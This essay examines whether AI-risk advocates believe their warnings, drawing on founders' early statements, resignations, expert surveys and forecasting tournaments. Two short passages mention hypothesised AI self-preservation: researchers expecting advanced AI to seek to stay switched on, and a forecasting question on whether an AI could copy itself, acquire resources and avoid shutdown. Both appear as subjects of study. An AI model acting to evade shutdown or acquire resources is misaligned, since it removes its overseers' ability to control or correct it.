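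One of the recipients, the Future of Life Institute, did have a connection to Musk. He had given it $10 million in 2015, and both he and the institute announced the gift at the time. Nothing OpenAI made public that autumn showed that Musk had paid or directed Encode or the Midas Project. Because Encode withheld its documents, this is weaker evidence of independence than a completed search would have been. It is still some evidence, because OpenAI was looking for payments from Musk, which would have helped its case.

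## What people said before they had a stake, and what they gave up

Risk advocates' personal histories offer two tests of whether they believe what they say, a question that even a complete list of payments would leave open. The first is whether someone held the belief before they could gain from it, because shares acquired in 2021 can't have caused a fear that their owner expressed in 2013. The second is whether they gave something up to state it, because people seldom make sacrifices to spread something they think is false.

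In October 2026 Scott Alexander applied both tests to the theory that AI companies warn of extinction to raise their share prices or to win rules that shut out competitors. He thinks this theory is clearly false, though he finds many other debates about AI hard to resolve. He argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, that experts outside the industry are just as worried (a claim he bases partly on a survey), and that the alleged plots would be foolish.

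### What the founders said early on

Alexander's oldest evidence about Amodei is a 62-page record, dated 27 October 2013, of a debate about AI strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and OpenAI did not exist. Taking part shows that he took the subject seriously, but not how likely he thought a disaster was. In 2017 he told 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, that he saw no reason in principle why artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at every kind of task, couldn't destroy humanity. He called this a "tail risk", an unlikely but terrible outcome. By then he had a professional stake because he worked on safety at OpenAI, although it was still a nonprofit.

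The 2017 interview is better evidence about the "cartel" charge. In it, Amodei said he hoped organisations developing AI could be made to cooperate on safety as their number grew. That year he also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI's executives build a coalition of laboratories, which might eventually work with an international body like NATO. Amodei's 2026 call for companies to slow down together resembles an idea he had supported nine years earlier at a different company. He can't have got the idea because of Anthropic's lead, though that lead may have made it more attractive to him.

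In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called for governments to regulate it. But he may already have been thinking about a project of his own. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. This private email, which became public in Musk's later lawsuit, is evidence that Altman took the technology seriously. It is weaker evidence that he feared it than a diary would be, because he was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whose support he wanted.

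Altman became more cheerful in public as OpenAI grew, though his fear should have grown too if his stake had caused it. He said in 2023 that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. A commenter on Lovely's article offered a cynical explanation, that Altman used the fear to raise money for a safety-minded nonprofit and dropped it once safety got in the way of profit. The dates fit that explanation about as well as they fit a sincere change of mind, but they fit badly with the theory that he warns of extinction whenever he has something to sell.

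Musk had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, when he called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, so Alexander isn't quite right that he had no business ventures in AI at that point. Musk said at the time that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology rather than to make a profit. According to OpenAI, which he has sued, he agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit structure, demanded full control and offered to merge it into Tesla. If so, he may have wanted to get richer, or he may have thought the technology could kill everyone and trusted nobody else with it.

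These records make it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear of extinction as advertising. However, Alexander chose leaders who had spoken early, and the evidence is less clear for some other founders. Shane Legg, for example, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind. An early statement also shows only where a belief came from. Amodei might have abandoned his fears by now if his company's reputation did not depend on them.

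Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google for a decade before he quit in 2023, after ChatGPT's release (CNN, 2026). Alexander mentions that Hinton quit, yet he also writes that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, was affiliated with a major AI company. That claim needs correcting. Hinton had a stake and left Google in order to speak, so Bengio, who stayed at a university, is a better example of an outsider.

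### The price of speaking

Courts use a version of the second test. American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. An exception in the Federal Rules of Evidence lets in certain statements by people who can't testify. The statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it.

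In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered the confession of a man caught with cocaine, who admitted his own part but said the drugs belonged to somebody else. The court ruled that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's interest covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker, since mixing truth with falsehood is a good way to shift blame. Warnings from AI executives are often mixed in a similar way. An executive who says that his own product could cause a catastrophe may be hurting his company. If he adds that governments should therefore trust careful companies like his, the damaging admission is no reason to believe that second claim.

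People who resign make a cleaner test, because they no longer have a company to promote. The following table lists four of them.

| Who left | What was at stake | Who says so | What they lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Shares he had already earned, at least 85% of his family's net worth; Alexander puts them at $2 million | Kokotajlo, Alexander | Possibly none of these shares, since Altman says OpenAI never took back anyone's |
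| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Shares due to start becoming his two months later; Alexander guesses millions of dollars | Coxon, Alexander | All his Anthropic shares; he keeps shares in OpenAI |
| Robert O'Callahan, Google, September 2026 | A high salary, amount not given | O'Callahan | Future pay; no report of lost shares |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Job offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, amounts not given | Engels | Whatever those jobs would have paid above his new one |

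When Kokotajlo resigned, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in Futurism, reported that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which left him free to criticise the company, though he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

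In *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Getahun reports that after Vox published its story, Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he hadn't known about it. Leaked documents cast doubt on his claim not to have known, since Gizmodo reported that he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. But the documents don't show that OpenAI took anyone's shares, so Kokotajlo may have risked most of his family's wealth without losing it. His refusal still counts as evidence of sincerity because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

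Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees receive no shares until they have been there for six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He could have waited two months, received some shares and then said the same things, so his loss is good evidence that he meant them. Alexander's estimate of millions is plausible for what Coxon might have earned by staying for years, but he would have received only part of that after two more months. It seems far-fetched that he was trying to make his remaining OpenAI shares more valuable by frightening people about AI, because he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and his complaint could lead to rules that hurt both.

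Some of Coxon's claims were also less dramatic than an attention-seeker might have made them. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would come under pressure to do so. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what their makers intend), responded publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Stanciuc (2026) reports the exchange in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger's admission could embarrass his employer, so self-interest explains it poorly.

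O'Callahan's case is unusual because he wrote about his fears while still employed. In November 2025, he said in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (O'Callahan, 2025) that he worked for Google DeepMind, believed AI would most likely be disastrous and thought about resigning almost every day. He stayed because he considered his own work far removed from improving AI. He left ten months later, explaining that his team's goal was to make AI much cheaper and faster. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reports that he had planned the date around a backpacking trip and denied any connection with the other resignations that month. If that is right, he did not simply copy Coxon.

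O'Callahan believes that technology workers who warn about AI are sincere, and he has seen no hard evidence that anyone hypes the danger to lift share prices or shut out rivals. The Chinese news report *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (凤凰网, 2026) relays his remarks from Business Insider. His opinion is useful evidence about his colleagues but much weaker evidence about executives, because he worked on chip-design tools and had little reason to hear executives discuss lobbying.

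### Rewards for leaving, and the people who stay

A resignation can also bring rewards, and someone who loses money by resigning can gain standing in a community that admires sacrifice. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). A member of an online forum popular with risk advocates asked Kokotajlo how much he had given up and suggested raising money to replace a substantial part of it. Kokotajlo gave an estimate but added that his family was doing fine. Engels joined METR, where concern about AI is an advantage.

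These rewards make motivated reasoning possible, but they lend little support to the charge of insincerity. Few people would give up most of their savings for the approval of a group whose central belief they privately thought was nonsense. A person who wanted that approval would more likely come to share the belief. O'Callahan explained his decision by his Christian faith, so he is unlikely to have been seeking the approval of effective altruists. But sacrifice does not show that a belief is true, since people have died for religions that contradict each other.

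Critics sometimes ask why, if the danger is real, so few people resign. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of sincerely worried employees would give up a large sum to speak out, and that 1% of those who privately think the danger is imaginary would do so for attention or another reward. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee's warnings are sincere should raise that to 91% if he gives up the money, but lower it only to 48% if he stays, because most sincere people would stay too.

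Resignations are also a poor measure of opinion inside the companies. Those who leave are probably more worried than average, so their departure makes the remaining staff look calmer. O'Callahan had heard that some of the strongest critics of AI had left DeepMind by the time he spoke to colleagues there in 2025. Even so, he didn't think he had met anyone who was strongly confident that humanity would avoid disaster and be glad it had built AGI. He also noticed that nobody raised the subject before he did, and that some colleagues said they would quit if Google offered erotic chat but did not say the same about the threat to human survival. This may mean their fear was shallow, or that people find it easier to act on a clear moral rule than on an uncertain forecast.

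Counting departures can also overstate support for concerns about extinction. CNN's list of people who left AI companies by February 2026 includes an OpenAI researcher who objected to the company's advertising plans, which are unrelated to extinction. Chughtai, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, resigned over catastrophic risk, and so did Engels, according to Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. Both men already worked on AI safety, a field people often enter because they are worried about such risks. Their resignations show how strongly they believed in the risk, but are much weaker evidence that an impartial person would come to believe in it after seeing the same systems.

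### Risk advocates who helped build the companies

The philosopher Émile Torres argues the opposite in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, saying that nobody has done more to speed up AI than the people who say it could kill everyone. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and later put $25 million into Anthropic. Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Summit, a conference where Hassabis and Legg spoke in 2010. Afterwards Hassabis approached the billionaire Peter Thiel, another of the summit's founders, who gave DeepMind $1.85 million to get started. Altman has since credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. In 2023 Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, and four months later he announced his own AI company.

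This conduct is a good reason to question these people's judgement, and Torres concludes that governments should stop listening to them. It is weaker evidence that they don't believe their warnings. Torres's own explanation is that many of them expect someone to build AGI eventually and think it should be them. That only makes sense if they believe AGI is coming and that it matters who builds it. The objection is also stronger against Tallinn, who stood to profit from the companies he financed, than against Yudkowsky, who mostly supplied ideas and introductions.

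Motivated reasoning seems more likely in people's belief that their own participation helps. O'Callahan heard the same defence from his colleagues, that somebody else would build AGI if they didn't and would probably do it worse. This might be true, but it is hard to disprove, and it allows someone who is frightened of AI to accept a large salary or valuable shares for building it. It therefore supplies the reasonable-sounding justification that, according to Kunda, motivated reasoning requires. A critic would have a much stronger case for accusing AI executives of biased reasoning about their own role than for accusing them of inventing the danger.

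Some risk advocates make a similar complaint about their own side. *What just happened?* describes people who accepted arguments about how to make AGI go well but almost never objected when others misused those arguments. It criticises the safety community for seldom challenging AI companies until recently, and names Alexander's early objection to OpenAI as one of the few exceptions. This reluctance is more consistent with a group that depends on the companies for jobs and access than with one that exaggerates danger at every opportunity.

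Companies have also resisted rules after warning the public. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models. The next year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement powers, then decided that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

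OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against a strong fear of extinction, since someone with that fear might be expected to accept an imperfect law. But it also counts against the theory that the company spreads fear in order to be regulated. A critic can answer that OpenAI wanted only rules that favoured it. That is possible, but the critic would then need to show that the rules OpenAI preferred would have hurt its competitors more than SB 1047 would have.

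### Why they don't bet on it

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who expect AI to cause extinction whether they are betting against the stock market. He suggests that if they really think the world is about to end, they should consider shares overpriced and trade on that belief.

The usual reply is that a bet against shares pays off only if prices fall while people are still alive to spend the money. AI might make companies richer until shortly before it kills everyone, in which case the bet would lose. Cowen's question has more force against someone who expects investors to become frightened well before the end, because prices should then fall in time.

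A better bet is to take money now and repay it only if the world survives. Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Invested at 2% above inflation, $100 would grow to about $129 by then, so the deal favours Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance of surviving is below about 65%. The sum is too small to prove much about his sincerity, but it shows that such bets are possible. Larger ones are harder to arrange because lenders want security, and most people can't borrow heavily at a low rate without it.

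How much people should change their finances also depends on how likely they think extinction is. A 10% chance spread over twenty years is roughly half a percent a year, which would justify saving slightly less for old age but not emptying a pension fund. Someone who thinks death within a decade is nearly certain should behave very differently. Soares has said he doesn't pay into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around, a choice that will cost him money if he is wrong.

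## Surveys and scored forecasts

The people who resign from AI companies or stop saving for old age are few, and many of them had already worked on AI safety. If money and friendships produce the fear of extinction, AI researchers without such ties should rarely share it. AI Impacts, whose 2023 survey drew complaints about the group's funders, has asked large numbers of them about the risk of extinction four times since 2016.

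### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers that researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

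Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Other researchers got a version limited to disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, or one limited to the next hundred years. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

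| Year of answers | Researchers | Median chance of extinction or something similar | Year by which they gave even odds of machines outdoing people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 figure, which came from a slightly different question about a long-run effect that is "extremely bad" (with human extinction as the example). In 2016 Anthropic did not exist and donors spent far less on AI safety than in 2023, yet the median was the same in both years. This counts against the view that donors bought the profession's opinion. The median rose only in the latest round, after researchers had also seen two years of rapid AI progress.

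Opinions changed less than the median's doubling from 5% to 10% suggests. The mean on the main question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People answer in round numbers, so the median jumps once just over half of them say 10% or higher. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% already did so in 2023, depending on the wording.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander relies on the fourth survey for his claim that outside experts are just as worried as company staff. He describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation, which makes their answers good evidence against the idea that only people with shares in AI companies fear extinction. But to make the comparison, he also needs a figure for company staff, and the survey team thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies because those companies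 now publish less at the conferences it sampled.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that in the 2023 round the median was at least 5% for academics and for industry researchers. So the worry was not confined to industry, although the median could have been 5% in one group and 10% in the other.

The respondents also don't sound like campaigners. When asked in 2024 which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one and 34% a slower one. Portfolio also reports that 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Of the respondents, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by a different team, reported 68% on a similar question, but it defined safety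 so broadly, as making systems more robust and trustworthy, that a researcher with no fear of extinction could easily agree.

### Who answered, and what they meant

Nine out of ten researchers did not reply to the fourth survey, and they may differ from those who did. Dietterich, who objected to the wording of the 2023 round, read the questions and declined to take part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She also complained that the list of conferences left out those on AI ethics.

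If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share of the profession would be 34%, not the 51% found in the survey. If they were four times as likely, it would be 21%. With 1,489 answers, the error from chance alone is only about 1.3 percentage points, so a higher response rate would improve the survey more than a longer mailing list would. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* made roughly this point about the 2023 round, which the commenter estimated had cost $138,000 in payments to respondents. The commenter suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each of them about $100.

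Grace has fairly good evidence that the distortion isn't very large. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts got replies from 15% of 18,459 working addresses. Of those who started the survey, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

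Her best evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. The survey's respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median chance of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Committed risk advocates can't have produced that number by taking the survey in disproportionate numbers. The newer median of 10% is more fragile. It would drop below 10% if just three in every hundred respondents were worried people whom a fair sample would have left out.

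Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in 2023 and regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Grace concedes that she doesn't know how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction and how much to other ways of losing control of the future. Some of their written comments suggest that the share for literal extinction is low. "Researchers see a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" is therefore a wrong summary of the result, though newspapers have printed similar ones.

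The numbers are also unstable. In 2023, researchers asked about losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked the general version of the question gave 5%, even though the general version includes every disaster that the narrower one does. In 2024, researchers gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042, and the same odds that all occupations would be automatable by 2098. Most respondents probably came up with a number on the spot. Dietterich doubts that they did a careful risk analysis, and they did not have to show one.

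Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that a group of respondents gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when they were first shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked to answer in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their 5% estimate would fall to about 1 in 20 million.

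Grace doubts that they would. She argues that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and many respondents gave numbers well above 5%. She also notes that people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest, whereas we would expect lower numbers from the lightning effect. Both replies are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tried the lightning version on AI researchers, though it would be cheap to do.

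Grace says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please any funder. She adds that it would be weird to spend $100,000 on paying respondents in order to reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose. That is a fair answer to a suspicion of rigging, but it doesn't address the funders' choice of topic. A donor who fears AI will pay for a survey that asks about extinction, and another donor might have paid for one that asked researchers to name their own worries.

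In a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The response rate was 4%, lower than in any AI Impacts survey, so this figure warrants at least as much caution as theirs. It is also compatible with the AI Impacts findings, since a person can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and still spend more time worrying about fake videos.

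Grace claims only that her surveys refute the old assurance that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they do. They also make it hard to argue that the worry exists only where effective altruists fund it. But they can't rule out a blind spot shared by the whole profession, because every respondent belongs to it.

### Which way a career in AI pulls

Comparing people who work in AI with the general public gives a hint about whether a stake in AI leads people to exaggerate or play down its danger. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes a newer survey in which 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact.

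If working in AI biases people's opinions, then judging by these figures it makes them more optimistic on the whole. That is a problem for critics who expect the industry's employees to warn of catastrophe more than anyone else. But practitioners also know more about AI than the public does, and people who like a technology are more likely to work on it, so self-interest may not explain any of the gap.

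Professional habits matter too. An academic AI researcher recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that colleagues used to avoid speculating about the future because their field had embarrassed itself with grand promises and then gone through slumps known as "AI winters". Less than a decade ago, when a stranger asked when the intelligence explosion would come, the researcher found the question too forward. Someone trained in that culture could dismiss talk of extinction because serious people didn't discuss such things, without any financial motive. The taboo may also have protected the field from nonsense.

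The public has no AI salaries to protect, but its opinion is weak independent evidence of the risk. In Public First's September 2026 poll for Politico, between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The interviews began the day after Amodei's essay on pacing was published, in a month full of news about rogue agents and resignations, so many respondents had probably just heard the warning from the people whose motives are in question.

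The newest poll of researchers that October, by the publication Cybernews, is too small to add much. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of 103 AI researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and that doesn't account for who chose to answer.

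### Two clusters of opinion

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked at the beliefs behind such numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements and said how well they knew various technical ideas.

The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that anyone can switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that powerful AI should come soon. The other group expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted more caution. Despite this split, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

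On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers' average response to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But very few safety researchers answered. Every average that Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that there were seven. Most came from one fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was working.

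The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. 63% of all respondents, and 70% of the academics, had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The phrase refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that better explanation of such concepts should come first. (His abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, but his own table implies that at least 37% knew a little about it.)

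Critics could read the same result differently, because familiarity with an idea can go with belief in it whether or not the idea is true. People who can explain what a rising sign is are more likely than others to believe in astrology, and people who understand how vaccines work are more likely to trust them. The correlation therefore can't show whether believers learned something true or merely joined a group that uses the vocabulary.

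It doesn't show bias in the sceptics either. A researcher who has never encountered the argument for instrumental convergence has not weighed it unfairly. She lacks information that safety researchers have, and they knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning topics such as Markov random fields. The two groups are therefore not quite peers in Ballantyne's sense, and they could learn from each other before anyone questions their motives. There would be more reason to suspect bias if someone had read the argument and could state it correctly, but still dismissed it with an objection already answered in it.

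In Grace's much larger sample, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates that were similar to or only somewhat higher than those of other researchers, which suggests that exposure alone has little effect. The wide gap in Field's data is between a handful of people who had chosen to work on AI safety and everyone else.

### How a field becomes nearly unanimous

That choice can produce overwhelming agreement without any bad reasoning. Take 20,000 AI researchers whose opinions match the 2024 survey, and suppose that each has thought carefully and that none will ever change their mind. Of those who put the risk at 25% or more, 1 in 20 goes to work on existential risk. Of those between 10% and 25%, 1 in 100 does, and of those below 10%, 1 in 1,000. A donor who prefers worried applicants then funds 60% of the first group, 40% of the second and 20% of the third. (The rates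 are invented.)

| | Risk below 10% | Risk from 10% to below 25% | Risk of 25% or more | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI researchers | 9,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 51% |
| Those who enter the field | 10 | 50 | 260 | 97% |
| Those the donor funds | 2 | 20 | 156 | 99% |

In this example, half of the profession thinks the risk is below 10%, but hardly anyone at the field's annual conference does. The difference arose mostly because people chose whether to enter the field based on their existing views, and the donor had little effect. From the conference alone, a critic might wrongly infer groupthink or bribery, and a risk advocate might wrongly infer that everyone who studies the question comes to agree.

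Suppose instead that the profession were much less worried, with only 5% of researchers putting the risk at 25% or more and another 10% in the middle. At the same rates, 87 people would enter the field, and 80% of them would still put the risk at 10% or more. So the level of agreement inside the field barely reflects opinion outside it. The field's size reflects it better, since 320 people entered in the first case and 87 in the second. But a donor could also enlarge the field by raising salaries, which would make its size misleading too.

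SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an example of such sorting. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. Geoffrey Irving put the chance at about one half. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Readers can learn from the interviews what worried insiders think and why, but can't use them to estimate how many insiders are worried.

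Survey respondents who agree may also be repeating one another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers that 241 AI models from 33 developers gave to AI Impacts' question. According to the paper, these answers are not independent judgements, because the models' training data probably included published polls of experts. This is an extreme case of the copying in the earlier worked example. Human researchers who read about the 2023 survey before answering the 2024 one could also have copied, though presumably less closely.

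Agreement that comes from selection still has some value as evidence. If the safety researchers chose their field because of a good argument, the argument is still good. But a reader learns nothing from the 99% in the last row of the table beyond what they already learned from the 51% in the first row.

### Forecasts that somebody can score

Surveys record opinions without testing their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped found, collects forecasts from experts, skilled forecasters and the public and then measures how accurate they were. Insider.gr, relaying Bloomberg, calls the institute's polls the best attempt at such predictions about AI.

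The institute's tournament on existential risk ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 experts on various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants first made forecasts alone and then debated in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

| By 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
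| AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The tournament's extinction figures are lower than those from AI Impacts, partly because it set a deadline and counted only outcomes with fewer than 5,000 survivors. The experts' estimate is still about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument hardly narrowed the difference.

Selection explains the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates at least as well as self-interest does. A critic might say that the experts' jobs depend on the danger and the superforecasters' jobs don't, but people who think a risk is large are also more likely to become experts on it. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters were selected too, mostly for their accuracy on questions about whether something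 unusual would happen within a year or so, for which a low probability is usually a good answer. The habit of giving low probabilities may serve them badly when they forecast the effects of a new technology over 78 years.

By the summer of 2025 the institute could score 38 of the shorter-range forecasts. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Across four such benchmark questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

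These results count against one version of the bias charge. If experts on AI risk exaggerated whatever made AI look powerful, their forecasts of its progress should have been too high, but they were too low. The Olympiad result is evidence for trusting the experts over the other group on the speed of AI, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3). The four questions together are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because the same surge in the technology settled all of them.

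The scores' relevance to extinction is much less clear. The institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of existential risk. The chance of extinction from AI is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by 2100, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. A superforecaster who estimated 0.38% when she gave even odds of its arrival, and who became certain of its arrival after the Olympiad, should double her estimate to 0.76%. That is still only about a quarter of the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, which the result of a mathematics contest can't settle.

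The institute tested this more directly in 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them spend weeks reading, arguing and looking for events that would change their minds. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. One of the best questions they found that would be settled by 2030 was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

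The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the long run. Asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or in well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. People whose opinions followed only from their interests or their camp would have little reason to agree so closely. The sceptics seem to have mostly expected slower change, with more time for corrections.

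Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used AI models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and had two people check the results for thirty speakers. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists differed mainly about causes and forecasts. For instance, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

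Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and beliefs about causes can be biased as easily as values can. But if the dispute is about whether failures are recoverable, as their finding suggests, observers can look for evidence in records of how companies handle real failures, whoever collects them.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts. Its median member expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio, and the public expects less than the experts on 71% of questions. For example, experts think generative AI will assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median is 10%. Such forecasts offer a fair test of the suspicion that executives talk up their products. The suspicion will gain support if progress keeps falling short of the executives'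 predictions, and lose some if the experts' forecasts again prove too low.

So far, people who predicted slow progress have had to revise their forecasts more. AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers on the year by which machines will have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task. Their estimate got earlier in each survey, moving from 2061 to 2042. Forecasters who had taken full account of the evidence should not have to revise in the same direction every time, although three revisions are too few to prove a pattern.

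### Dates just within a lifetime

A forecast can also reflect the forecaster's hopes. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who longed to upload their minds into computers tended to expect the technology to arrive around the time they turned seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly generalized this into the "Maes-Garreau law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people expect an advance they hope for to arrive at the last moment when they could still benefit from it.

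Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in 2012 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They collected 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive, and compared the dates with the life expectancies of the predictors whose ages they knew. The dates did not cluster shortly before the predictors' likely deaths, as they should have if the law held. A more noticeable pattern was that over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the predictor's age.

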